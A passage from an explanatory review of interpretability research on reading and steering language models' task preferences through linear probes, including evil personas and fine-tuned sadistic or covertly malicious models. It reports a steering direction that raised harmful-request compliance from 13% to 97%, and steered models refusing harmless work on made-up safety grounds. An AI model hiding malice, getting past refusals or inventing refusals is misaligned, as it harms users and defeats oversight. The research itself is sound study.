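The source of the remaining lead is less clear. Part of it could come from understanding the text better, since Gemma has more than three times as many parameters as the encoder and Qwen has about fifteen times as many. Part could also come from information about the particular model's preferences, which no outside encoder has. Predicting one model's utilities from another model's activations could separate these explanations. If the second model understands the text equally well but its activations predict the first model's choices less accurately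 than the first model's own activations do, the difference must come from information specific to the first model. This test needs models with clearly different preferences, which may be difficult to arrange because Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable.

The comparison with Gemma before chat training has a similar ambiguity. Chat training improved the probe most on safety-related topics, maths and coding, which developers concentrate on. This fits the idea that training instils preferences and the probe detects them. But chat training also teaches a model to gather information at the boundary between the user's message and its own reply, which is where the probe reads. A model without chat training may hold the same information elsewhere.

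The base model's own score of 0.63 is equally hard to explain, because a model that only continues text has no settled preferences between tasks. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* offers two explanations. The base model may already represent what the character it is writing would value, and chat training may then reuse that mechanism for the assistant. Or it may represent complicated descriptive features that only correlate with value, much as an animal might represent "this leads to food" without that representation being a desire.

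### An encoder that carries some value

The baseline assumes that a text encoder captures what a text describes, not how good or bad it is. The toothbrush result already casts doubt on this, since a direction that ranks scenarios by pleasantness is at least weakly evaluative. Gilg and colleagues found more evidence against it. They had a language model rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one on a similar subject, then tested how well each probe separated the two groups. The encoder's probe did better than the probe on the chat model's activations at the end of the user's message. It was also competitive at separating true statements from false ones and at separating statements by political side.

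They suggest that the target is partly responsible. Both probes learn to predict utilities, so both will pick up whatever evaluative information their vectors contain. Beating the encoder is therefore more impressive, because its probe can use information about value too. But this also means that the baseline does not separate description from evaluation, so a lead over it does not measure how much evaluative information the other probe uses.

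*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), a paper about people's agreement with written opinions, shows how such a mixture can go unnoticed. Text embeddings carry stance and values alongside style and wording, and in ordinary data these tend to vary together. The paper compares probes on a standard encoder and on one tuned to suppress style and wording. The two scored almost the same on ordinary test data, 77.6 and 78.0, but the probe on the standard encoder lost accuracy on harder cases, where similar wording no longer went with similar preferences. The ordinary test could not penalise the irrelevant features, and tests on held-out tasks from familiar topics have the same limitation.

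### Removing the direction and fitting again

If a probe mixes a general signal with topic-specific clues, it should be possible to pull them apart. Gilg and colleagues use repeated projection. They fit a probe, remove its direction from every activation, fit a new probe to what remains, and continue. Removing the direction w from an activation x means subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

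x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w

In the toy example from the beginning, w·w is 0.9 and the limerick's w·x is also 0.9, so the limerick's activation changes from (1.5, 0.4, −1.0) to (0.7, 0.9, −1.1). For the postal addresses, w·x was already 0, so their activation stays the same. Both tasks now score 0.2, the value of the constant b, so the old probe can no longer distinguish them. A new probe can separate them only by using a different direction.

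Gilg and colleagues removed directions one after another at layer 32 of Gemma and trained new probes. The probes' correlation barely fell on familiar topics, however many directions were removed, but it collapsed on unseen topics after the first removal. This time they calculated the correlation within each topic and averaged the results, so differences between topics could not inflate it. They conclude that several directions predict utilities, but that only the first carries a signal that generalises, while the later ones encode topic-specific confounds.

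The experiment confirms that the topic objection was serious. Probes made almost entirely of topic-specific clues matched the original probe on familiar topics, as the invented three-topic example would suggest, so those clues alone could have produced the correlation of 0.867 there. The experiment also shows that the original probe contained something beyond those clues, which lay close to a single direction.

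Repeated projection concentrates the general signal but doesn't identify it, so the signal may not be an evaluation. Any feature that occurs across topics and correlates with Gemma's choices would behave the same way. Harmfulness is an obvious candidate, since a request for fiction, code or business advice can be harmful or innocent. Another is whether a task allows an open-ended answer or requires tedious formatting. Because the probe reads the model's internal state just before the model replies, it may even detect whether the reply will be a refusal.

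Despite the collapse, the second direction still predicted utilities almost as well as the first when Gilg and colleagues had Gemma play other characters. Its median correlation with the characters' utilities was 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the first direction. They therefore claim that a direction with these properties exists, but not that it is the only one.

### How early the score appears

A model presumably has to work out what a request is before it can favour or disfavour it, and that should take several layers. If a probe can already read the score in the first few layers, the score is more likely to reflect the request's wording than the model's evaluation of it.

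Gilg and colleagues fitted probes at 20 of Gemma's 62 layers. The correlation between the probes' predictions and the utilities was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly through the first half of the network, levelled off between layers 26 and 35 with a peak of 0.835 at layer 29, and then declined slowly. The probes therefore explained about 36% of the variation in utilities at layer 2 and 70% at the peak. The layer 2 probe explains about half as much as the best probe in this scan, even though the model has hardly begun to process the text, because individual words such as "bribe" or "integer" already carry much of the information.

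The other half appears gradually, and no single layer stands out as the place where an evaluation arises. From about layer 26 onward, the probe directions at neighbouring layers nearly coincide, and a probe fitted at one of these layers works well at another. The directions in the early layers are almost at right angles to these, and early probes do poorly on late activations.

This could mean that early layers encode clues from the wording, which later layers replace with something more abstract. It could also mean that the model moves the same information from one set of directions to another across layers. Testing the layer 2 probe on unseen topics would help distinguish these explanations. If its score of 0.6 depends on vocabulary, it should fall much further than the late probe's score.

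### What cannot be settled in one context

Every test so far uses the same context, the ordinary assistant with no special instructions, and each task has exactly one utility. Under these conditions, we cannot tell from a probe's predictive accuracy whether it reads the model's evaluation of a task or a description of the task.

Even a correlation of 1 on entirely new topics would not show whether a probe reads the model's evaluation of a task or computes the same value from descriptive features. Suppose the evaluation of a task t depends on the context c, and call it v(t, c). In a fixed context c₀, v(t, c₀) depends only on the text of the task, so it is a property of the text, like length or topic but more complicated. A probe that computes this property from descriptive features would match the utilities as well as one that reads the evaluation itself. For example, if Gemma favours tasks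 that are harmless, creative and short, then harmlessness, creativity and brevity in the right proportions will predict its choices in every topic and every dataset.

Better baselines and stricter splits can rule out particular descriptions of what the probe reads, and have ruled out the simple ones. To go further, researchers have to change the model's preferences while keeping the task the same, as in the example of the villain and the phishing email.

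## Does the readout change when the model's preferences change?

Gilg and colleagues change a model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same by putting an instruction, either a sentence or a character description, before each task. They fit a probe on the ordinary assistant, keep its weights fixed, and check whether its score changes with the model's choices.

### "You adore cheese"

The mildest instructions state a single like or dislike. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tests such instructions on eight subjects, including cheese, cats and rainy weather. Each subject has one prompt expressing love for it, one expressing hatred, and six new tasks about it. For every task, the researchers recorded how much the prompt changed Gemma's probability of choosing the task and how much it changed the probe's score. The two changes correlated at 0.95 on tasks about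 the subject in the prompt, and at 0.65 across all tasks.

A correlation of 0.95 is easier to reach here than it looks, because the "love" prompts push choices up and the "hate" prompts push them down, so the points form two clusters. If every true shift is +1 or −1 and both measures add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is 1/1.09, or about 0.92, even though the score captures only the sign of each shift. Getting the sign right still rules out a pure topic detector, whose score would not change with the prompt.

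A more demanding test repeats all the pairwise comparisons under each prompt and fits new utilities. These correlated with the old ones at only 0.11, so a probe that only tracked the assistant's usual ranking could have scored little better than that. The probe did follow the new preferences, but with a clear loss of accuracy. Its scores correlated with the new utilities at 0.63 and picked out the preferred task in 66% of pairs, compared with 0.86 and 77% without any prompt.

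The readout might track these changes simply by detecting when a task mentions something the prompt has praised, without weighing the task as a whole. Gilg and colleagues therefore tested instructions that conflicted with other preferences. In one set, the prompt concerns cheese but the task is a maths problem about cheese, which Gemma would normally like because it is maths. In the other, the prompts come in opposing pairs: "You love cheese; you find math tedious" and "You love math; you find cheese tedious". Both prompts praise one part of the task and criticise the other, so counting praise would give the same result for both. To shift in the right direction, the score has to reflect how much Gemma cares about each part. On the targeted tasks, the shifts in score and in choice correlated at 0.86 in the first set and 0.88 in the second, which covered 48 conditions.

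The subtlest edit changes one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. For example, the character is fascinated by TED talks on AI in one version and finds them painfully dull in the other. The other nine sentences and all 50 tasks are identical. Across pairs of versions, the probe ranked the task matching the edited sentence first of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and in 26 of 28 on Qwen. In the four misses on Gemma, that task came second, behind a similar one. Both misses on Qwen involved the same maths problem.

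Gilg and colleagues argue that a descriptive probe should not respond to such an edit, but a probe that describes the whole prompt could match the sentence about TED talks to the task. The biography test therefore shows mostly that the readout is sensitive and specific. The opposing pairs are better evidence that the readout reflects evaluation, because the prompt doesn't specify how to weigh the two preferences against each other.

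### Damien Kross

The next test gives the model a whole character instead of a single preference. The prompt for the evil persona, Damien Kross, describes him as someone who enjoys suffering and is disgusted by constructive work. Gilg and colleagues reused their harmful requests and harmless rewrites, about 500 of each, and measured the gap between the probe's scores for the two groups. A negative gap means the harmful requests score lower.

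On Gemma, the gap was −4.52 for the ordinary assistant and +1.15 under the evil persona, so the harmful texts now scored higher. With the text-encoder baseline, the gap went from −3.23 to −1.01, so the harmful texts still scored lower.

This clean flip appeared only on Gemma, and only in the prefilled assistant turn, where the text is placed in the model's reply as though the model had written it. At the end of the user's message, where the researchers fitted the probe, the gap narrowed on both models but did not change sign. The same was true of Qwen in the assistant turn.

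A smaller gap between the readings for harmful and harmless texts is only weak evidence that the readout follows the model's preferences. The encoder's gap shrank by more than two thirds under the evil prompt, although the encoder has no part in Gemma's choices. The gap also shrank in every condition under Aura, a persona who believes she has experiences and dislikes being treated as a tool. Her prompt doesn't give her a taste for harm, and tasks about scams and bribery are among her least favourite. Adding a long character description apparently narrows the gap whoever the character is, so only a change in the gap's sign is hard to explain that way.

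Even the change of sign has a rival explanation. At the end of a prefilled reply, the score may partly reflect whether the text is in character, and harmful text is out of character for the assistant but not for Damien Kross. On Gemma, the probe also changes sign for true and false statements when the persona is a compulsive liar, which fits either explanation. On political statements, Democratic and Republican personas produced a clean reversal on Qwen, but on Gemma the gap was large for the Democrat and close to zero for the Republican.

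It is also unclear how far the gap should have moved. Gemma's utilities as Damien Kross correlate at −0.146 with its utilities as the assistant, so the two sets are closer to unrelated than to opposite. In one transcript, Gemma was asked under the evil prompt what makes a meaningful life, and it declined the role and recommended empathy. A readout that moved all the way to +4.52 would have overstated the change.

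### Using the assistant's probe on other characters

Comparing harmful and harmless texts tests one dimension. To test the whole ranking, Gilg and colleagues measured utilities separately for the assistant and six prompted characters. To find characters with distinct tastes, they ran 15 candidates on 500 tasks, grouped those with similar utilities, and chose from different groups. The final six were a mathematician, a strategist who craves influence, a contrarian, a slacker who avoids effort, and two named characters, Aura and Damien Kross. Among these six and the assistant, no two sets of utilities correlated above 0.51.

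If the assistant's probe kept giving the assistant's ranking whoever was speaking, its scores for Damien Kross, the evil persona, would correlate with his utilities at about −0.13. This baseline multiplies the probe's correlation with the assistant's utilities (about 0.87) by the correlation between the two characters' utilities (−0.146), and it assumes that the probe's errors are unrelated to Kross's preferences. The actual correlation was +0.243, so the same weights produce a different ranking when applied to the evil persona's activations, one that leans toward his preferences and away from the assistant's.

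The probe's correlation with this character's utilities is 0.243, which accounts for about 6% of their variation, compared with about 75% for the assistant's own utilities. For this character, the probe tracks only a small part of the change in preferences.

Seven probes, each fitted to one character and tested on the other six, beat the baseline in all 42 combinations. The correlation averaged over these combinations was about 0.44 at every layer from 25 to 53.

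Probes differ widely in how well they transfer from one character to another. The contrarian's probe transfers best, although it predicts the contrarian's own utilities least accurately, while the slacker's transfers worst but predicts the slacker best. This is likely because the slacker wants short, easy tasks, and shortness is visible in the text. A probe can use such features to predict his utilities well, but they help little with other characters. The contrarian avoids whatever looks like the obvious choice, regardless of topic, so his probe has fewer shortcuts to learn.

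The researchers found an average cosine similarity of only 0.09 between the probes' weight vectors, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They warn against concluding that each character has a separate mechanism. Activations hardly vary along some directions, so two weight vectors can differ greatly along those directions and still give nearly the same scores. The transfer figures are therefore better evidence of whether characters share a mechanism than the angles between vectors are.

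### What the probe brings with it

If a probe read only the active character's evaluation, its errors on a new character should not resemble the character it came from. They do. For the 30 combinations that leave out the assistant, Gilg and colleagues compared each probe's scores with three sets of utilities:

| Compared with the utilities of | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The character the probe was fitted on | 0.674 |
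| The character active during the test | 0.43 |
| The ordinary assistant | 0.375 |

When the mathematician's probe scores tasks for the strategist, for example, its ranking will usually resemble the mathematician's more than the strategist's. Removing the part of the scores that the active character's utilities explain lowered the first figure only from 0.674 to 0.672. Much of what the probe reads is attached to the tasks and does not change with the character. Content such as "This is a proof, and proofs are good" would behave this way.

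Fitting the probe on several characters at once reduces the problem. With the total number of fitting tasks held at 2,000, the average correlation on an unseen character rose from 0.49 when fitting on one character to 0.71 when fitting on four. When the mathematician loves proofs and the slacker hates them, the fit can't give "proof" a consistent weight and has to rely more on whatever accompanies liking in all the characters. The rise is probably the most direct evidence that the characters share something a probe can find.

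The same data bear on the "Shoggoth" picture of one agent behind every persona. If that agent were the assistant, every probe's scores should be pulled toward the assistant's preferences, whichever characters were involved. Gilg and colleagues removed the part of the scores that could be explained by the character the probe was fitted on and the active character, then checked whose utilities the remainder resembled. They found no special pull toward the assistant, which came second to the mathematician and was tied with Aura and the strategist within the noise.

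This counts against an assistant-like core, but not against every kind of core. An underlying agent might have preferences unlike any of the seven sets the researchers measured, and they can't use this test to find a ranking that nobody has written down.

### Characters trained into the weights

All of these characters come from descriptions in a prompt. Developers also change a model's character by training, which leaves no description in the context for a probe to detect.

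On Llama-3.1-8B, the assistant's probe passed this version of the test. Gilg and colleagues measured utilities on 1,000 tasks for eleven published variants of the model, each fine-tuned toward a trait such as sarcasm, remorse or poeticism. The probe beat the baseline on all eleven. They also tested a twelfth variant, trained to hide malice in advice that looks helpful. Its utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original assistant's and at +0.25 with the probe's predictions. The probe results use the best of five layers for each variant, so they are somewhat inflated.

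The test failed on Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers fine-tuned the model into a sadist using 1,485 examples, half from a sadistic character and half giving harmful medical and financial advice. The fine-tuned model chose the harmful task in 78% of pairs and refused only 4% of the time. The assistant's probe scored −0.10 on the sadist's utilities, and a probe fitted on the sadist scored +0.05 on the assistant's. Each probe worked in its own setting, scoring 0.94 for the assistant and 0.71 for the sadist, so both sets of preferences were readable, but neither probe could read the other set.

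Gilg and colleagues describe this as a limit on transfer to characters in the weights. The character itself may matter as much as the training, because an earlier attempt with a prompted sadist on Gemma had failed too:

| Character | Model | Source of the character | Correlation with the assistant's utilities | Assistant's probe on the character's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damien Kross | Gemma | prompt | −0.146 | +0.243 |
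| Hidden malice | Llama | fine-tuning | −0.14 | +0.25 |
| Sadist | Gemma | prompt | reversed by topic | −0.16 |
| Sadist | Qwen | fine-tuning | reversed by topic | −0.10 |

The probe works on the two characters whose utilities are only slightly opposed to the assistant's, but fails on the two sadists, who rank harmful requests near the top. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* also reports a villain who turned out not to be very evil, and whose utilities the probe predicted at 0.38. On this small sample, the probe transfers less well as a character's preferences on harm get closer to a true reversal of the assistant's, which is the case that would matter most for monitoring a model.

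However, the readout may have changed even if the score is near zero. If a sadist's utilities correlated at −0.5 with the assistant's, an unchanged probe with an accuracy of 0.94 would score about −0.47. A score of −0.10 would then mean that the readout had lost most of the assistant's ranking without coming to match the sadist's.

Fine-tuning may also rotate the direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to give bad medical advice, which made it broadly misaligned. A probe for true statements fitted after this training had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with one fitted before. Half of the sadist's training data came from the same family of harmful advice. But the old probe still detected the change in Llama, so a rotation of that size would explain only part of Qwen's failure.

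Gilg and colleagues have narrowed their claim as the evidence has weakened. In an earlier abstract, they called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the current one, they claim only that "some preference information transfers" between the prompted personas they tested. They suggest that a smaller model such as Gemma may compress several characters' preferences into one shared space, while a larger one has room to keep them separate. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* also supports the narrower claim, with evidence from traits such as assertiveness. The direction extracted for the same trait differs between prompted personas, and these differences are associated with differences in how well probes work.

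### Values from training and values from a prompt

A prompt that describes a character specifies the character's values and instructs the model to follow them. The instruction alone could change a probe's score if the probe detected obedience to the prompt.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tried to separate the two. They used about 26,000 real user queries and the ten values in Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which include benevolence, power and security. Three small open-weight models, including Qwen2.5-7B, answered each query twice, once with no instruction about values and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular one. Another model then marked which replies expressed the value. For each value and condition, the researchers averaged the activations over replies that expressed the value and subtracted the average over replies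 that didn't. This gives each value an intrinsic vector, from the replies without an instruction, and a prompted vector, from the replies with one.

The two vectors for each value partly overlap, and the shared part seems to represent the value's meaning. When Han and colleagues plotted the shared parts for all ten values, similar values such as benevolence and universalism lay near each other and opposed ones lay apart, roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. The differences between each value's two vectors showed no such pattern.

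To find what each vector adds, they removed its overlap with the other by the same kind of projection that Gilg and colleagues used on their probes, and steered Qwen with the remainder. The outcome was the change in the model's answers to a standard values questionnaire, scored from 1 to 6 and averaged over five languages:

| Vector | Whole | After removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.47 |
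| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.62 |

The prompted vector therefore contains a good deal that the intrinsic one does not, and much of it isn't specific to any value. Subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one leaves a similar direction for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along the average of these differences raised its compliance with harmful requests in one jailbreak test from 13% to 97%, even though the direction came from prompts about values such as tradition and security. Han and colleagues interpret this shared direction as a general signal for following instructions.

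The questionnaire overstates the contrast, because a model scores higher when it states the value in the prompt's own terms. In free-form answers, scored out of 10, the two remainders had almost the same effect (+0.48 and +0.52). "Intrinsic" is also too strong a name. The vector separates replies that express a value from replies that don't, so it may represent the text of the replies as much as any value the model holds.

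Still, a prompted character probably does add a compliance signal, and Gilg and colleagues have to show that their probe isn't just detecting that. They note that they fitted the probe without any character prompt, that it works on the Llama variants, which have no such prompt, and that it tracks the model's choices when instructions conflict. They also steered Damien Kross toward helpful tasks, whereas making him more obedient should have led him to choose worse ones. Together, these results make it unlikely that the probe detects only compliance, but they don't rule out that compliance contributes. Han and colleagues' results suggest that this contribution would be largest for prompted characters, which provide most of the transfer evidence.

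### Changes over a single conversation

The readout can change without a character prompt. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B yes-or-no questions and fitted a probe at the answer token to separate right answers from wrong ones. They fitted a similar probe on questions about ethics. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The scores from both probes changed sign, so the unethical answers now scored as more ethical.

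These probes may have been detecting the answer the model was expected to give, which is usually the true or ethical one. Lampinen and colleagues suspected this too, and refitted the factual probe with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to give the same output whichever way the model was answering. They do not report doing the same for ethics, so the ethical flip may only reflect a change in the expected answers.

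By the end of longer and more natural conversations, the repaired probe's output also changed sign on questions about the conversation's topic, but stayed roughly the same on basic science. In one conversation, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In another, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma's answers changed in the same way. It answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly without the conversation and none of them after it, but still got 95% of the general questions right.

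Several variations suggest that the role the model is playing causes these shifts. Gemma had not produced either of the replayed conversations, but a similar conversation with Gemma itself gave similar results. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readout swung back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story on the same theme, clearly labelled as a story, had much less effect. The shifts were strongest in the 27-billion-parameter model, weaker at 12 billion and mostly absent at 4 billion.

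Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations and read the activations after the answer had been written, so the probes may not reflect anything that produced it. Other results on truth show smaller changes. When Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures, their probe still classified most falsehoods that the figure would have believed as false.

Preferences between tasks could drift in the same way, although none of these experiments fitted a preference probe over the course of a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied when models slip out of their default character. They recorded average activations while three open-weight models played hundreds of roles, then defined an axis from the average role to the default assistant. Coding and other bounded tasks kept the models near the assistant's end, while emotional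 disclosures by the user and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character.

The value a model expresses can also fade back toward its default during a conversation. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) instructed models, including Gemma-3-27B, to express strong benevolence or its opposite in the first of 100 turns, then gave no further instruction. Both effects drifted toward neutral, the negative one slightly faster. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that even when the model wasn't steered, a value it expressed strongly in its first reply weakened over later turns toward the level the simulated user was pushing for. Both papers measured what the models wrote, not their activations, but the results make it doubtful that a probe fitted on single prompts would describe a model fifty turns into a conversation.

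### What could be stable

The assistant's ranking does stay stable under the conditions in which researchers usually measure it. Gilg and colleagues added the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and measured Gemma's utilities again on 200 tasks. The new utilities correlated at 0.975 with those measured with no prompt. In this sense, a model has stable values as long as it keeps playing the same character.

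Outside those conditions, only the broad order of preferences is stable. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. None of the instructions named a character. Across 50 outcomes, categories that ranked high in one setting also ranked high in the others, but the order within a category often changed. The rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

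This resembles what Buchanan and Foster found with investments, where the ordering of preferences was more stable than their intensity. It also limits which preferences a probe can faithfully capture, because a score fitted to utilities from a bare question reflects the exchange rates found with that question. Trhlik and colleagues found that the bare question isn't a neutral average of the other settings. In their separate comparisons of countries, it gave results near one end of the range, and every model favoured the Global North more than it did on average across settings.

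A second possibility is that the scale is stable even though each character places things differently on it. The characters would then share one direction for "favoured by whoever is speaking". The 42 comparisons and the gain from fitting on several characters support this. However, the probes are biased toward the character they came from, so they don't purely measure what the speaker favours, and they may not work at all for the two sadists. Gilg and colleagues also repeatedly removed directions and refitted. The third direction still predicted the utilities of characters with positive tastes at about 0.50, but this fell to 0.16 when a prompt inverted the assistant's preferences. If they had tested only agreeable characters, that direction would have looked like part of the scale.

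The remaining possibility is that the model keeps some value under every character. None of these experiments found such a value, though the only one they tested for directly was a pull toward the assistant. It may also be unclear what would hold such a value. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider which entity, if any, should count as a mind when a language model runs. They favour three candidates: the running instance of the model in a single conversation, a persona within one such instance, and a persona across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. If a preference score changes halfway through a conversation, the first view implies that one subject has changed its mind, while the second allows that one subject may have replaced another.

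## Do the decoded directions control the model's choices?

A score that tracks a model's preferences across characters may still play no part in its choices. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a résumé-screening model, which may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. To find out whether a direction affects a choice, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the choice changes.

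### Reading a signal that the model doesn't use

A probe can predict a model's choice from activations that don't influence it, if the same feature of the task affects both. For example, Gemma may avoid a task because it asks for something harmful, and the harmful content may also change activations that play no part in the choice. A probe fitted to those activations will still predict the choice.

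*Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) reports a direction in Gemma 3 4B that can be decoded but does not appear to control the model's choices. People who have lost money tend to take more risk while the loss is only on paper and less once they have settled it. Walsh and Barkett took the difference between the model's average activations on prompts about settled outcomes and on prompts about paper ones. This direction separated the two kinds of prompt on new examples. They then added it to the activations while the model chose a wager of up to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every steering strength, and the mean wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whether they steered toward "settled" or toward "paper". However, steering also barely changed the model's answer when they asked it directly whether an outcome was settled. Adding the direction may therefore have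 little effect on the model's answers in general, not just on its wagers.

Steering along a probe's weights can also fail to change the model's choice, even when the probe is accurate. Suppose an activation has two entries, p + n and n, where p is how much the model favours a task and n is unrelated noise. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers p exactly, because the noise cancels. But if later layers base the choice on the sum of the two entries, p + 2n, steering along (1, −1) has no effect, because adding any multiple of it leaves the sum unchanged. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weights of 150 probes with the directions along which the activations varied with the probed property. The median cosine similarity was only 0.30 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

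A probe can combine features that strongly affect the model's answers with others that have little effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth on Gemma-2-9B, using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into thousands of simpler features. Only about 12% of the features that the probe weighted most were also among those to which the model's "True" or "False" answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted highly flipped 6%, although it changed the probe's score much more.

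A direction is merely correlated with a choice if changing it has no effect. Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient, meaning that changing it alone can change the choice, and removal tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the choice changes without it. Suppose ten directions each add 1 to the limerick's lead over the postal addresses, for a total lead of 10. Removing one direction leaves a lead of 9, so the model still picks the limerick. Subtracting 11 along that direction instead reverses the choice. Each direction is therefore sufficient but not necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also distinguishes sufficiency from necessity, for experiments that copy activations between prompts.

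### Steering Gemma between two tasks

Gilg and colleagues give Gemma a prompt with two tasks to choose between. As it processes the prompt, they add a preference vector to the layer-23 activations at one task's tokens and subtract it at the other's. The vector comes from a probe fitted on the ordinary assistant at the same layer. They measure the size of the added or subtracted vector as a fraction of the typical activation norm at that layer.

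As the push goes from 6% against a task to 6% in its favour, the chance that Gemma chooses the task rises from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Pushing along a random direction has no effect. The two ends of the range are symmetric because favouring one task is the same intervention as disfavouring the other. The vector is therefore enough to control the choice. However, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a vector with such control is not necessarily the variable the model itself uses. It is also not the only such vector. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) identify another, an axis shared by several kinds of judgment.

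Gilg and colleagues chose layer 23 using 50 pairs of tasks and pushes of up to 5%, then tested it on 150 pairs, 38 of which included a task from the first 50 pairs. They extended the displayed range to 6% only after seeing the results on the 150 pairs, so they call the range exploratory. An effect this large is unlikely to depend on the last percentage point, but the 0.99 figure comes from a favourable setting. Beyond 6%, Gemma's text starts to lose coherence.

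The earlier *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* found a much weaker effect. Steering with the direction from layer 31 shifted choices by about 17 percentage points, even though it was tested only on pairs on which Gemma was undecided. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference. When Gilg and colleagues later tried 20 layers, steering worked best between layers 17 and 26 and hardly at all above layer 35, whereas their probes read utilities most accurately at around layers 29 to 32.

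Steering only one of the two tasks roughly halves the effect. When both tasks are harmless, nearly all of the remaining effect comes from steering a task down, while steering one up leaves its chance of being chosen near 0.5. This would make sense if the ordinary assistant already favours harmless tasks about as much as the signal allows. The evil persona, Damien Kross, has more room to favour them, and when Gemma plays him, steering up one of two harmless tasks raises its chance of being chosen above 0.7.

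### Steering other characters

The same vector also controls choices under the six prompted characters, with an average swing of about 0.90 between the two ends of the range. This holds even for Damien Kross, although the assistant's probe explains only about 6% of the variation in his utilities. The two results are compatible because strong steering can override whatever else goes into a choice, so a large swing doesn't show that his preferences ordinarily depend on this direction.

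Each of these characters comes from a prompt, so the vector might just make the model follow that prompt more closely. This objection is serious because Han and colleagues found a general signal for following instructions. The main evidence against it is that Gilg and colleagues could steer Damien Kross toward helpful tasks. Given one harmful and one harmless task, he mostly picked whichever one they steered him toward, even when that choice contradicted his description.

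They also moved his description to an earlier turn, followed by the reply "Understood.", and then offered the tasks. His chance of choosing the steered task ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, compared with 0.06 to 0.94 when the description and tasks were in the same message. The effect therefore depends little on having the description next to the tasks.

Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma while it answered open-ended questions. Positive steering made Damien Kross's answers more evil, raising their average rating from 3.14 to 4.9, while the ordinary assistant's answers stayed at the bottom of the scale. This supports the view that the direction represents the active character's evaluation rather than one fixed value. But the obedience objection explains the result equally well, because a more obedient model would also play the villain more convincingly.

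Steering also changes the attitude of the ordinary assistant, which has no character prompt to obey. Negative steering made it refuse harmless requests on made-up safety grounds. Positive steering made it state preferences of its own and turn down work as beneath it. Neither behavior is obedience to the user. The direction also affects other safety-relevant behavior.

These tests make simple obedience unlikely, but Gilg and colleagues concede that the tests don't exclude every explanation based on instruction following or on how salient a task is. Salience is harder to rule out, because a direction that marked one task as "the one to pick" would steer every character's choices without representing the task as good. Asking the model which task it would rather drop could separate these explanations. Pushing the limerick up should make the model drop the postal addresses if the direction represents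 value, but drop the limerick if the direction marks the option to pick.

Ratings give some support to the value reading. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* had Gemma rate one task at a time, with no second task to compare. Steering at the start of its reply moved the ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". But steering the task's own tokens, which control the choice, had no noticeable effect on the ratings. This experiment used the direction from layer 31, which may again be part of the reason.

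### Qwen reads well but does not steer

The probe is more accurate on Qwen-3.5-122B than on Gemma, but steering hardly changes Qwen's choices. Across six layers, the swing in choices ranged from −0.05 to 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. At the layer where Gilg and colleagues got the largest swing, the probe's scores correlated with utilities at 0.946, compared with 0.874 at Gemma's steering layer. They also tried much larger pushes at that layer, up to twice the typical length of an activation, but the swing stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 and did not grow with the push.

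They suggest that Qwen's architecture may be responsible. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, and other researchers have found that steering along a single direction has weaker effects in such models. But similar gaps between reading and steering occur elsewhere. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied language models' failures on medical tasks and found no relation between a probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on it (correlation −0.002).

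The Qwen experiment was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks, and it missed the part of the network where steering seems most likely to work. Gemma's best layers for steering, 17 to 26 of 62, lie between about 27% and 42% of the way through. None of the six Qwen layers falls in that range; they lie at 25%, 50%, 58%, 69%, 79% and 90%. Gilg and colleagues tried the larger pushes only at 79%, where steering also fails on Gemma. The null result shows that an accurate probe at a layer does not guarantee that its direction can steer the model's choices there. It is much weaker evidence that Qwen has no direction that can steer them, and a scan between a quarter and a half of the way through would be a better test.

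### Removing the direction

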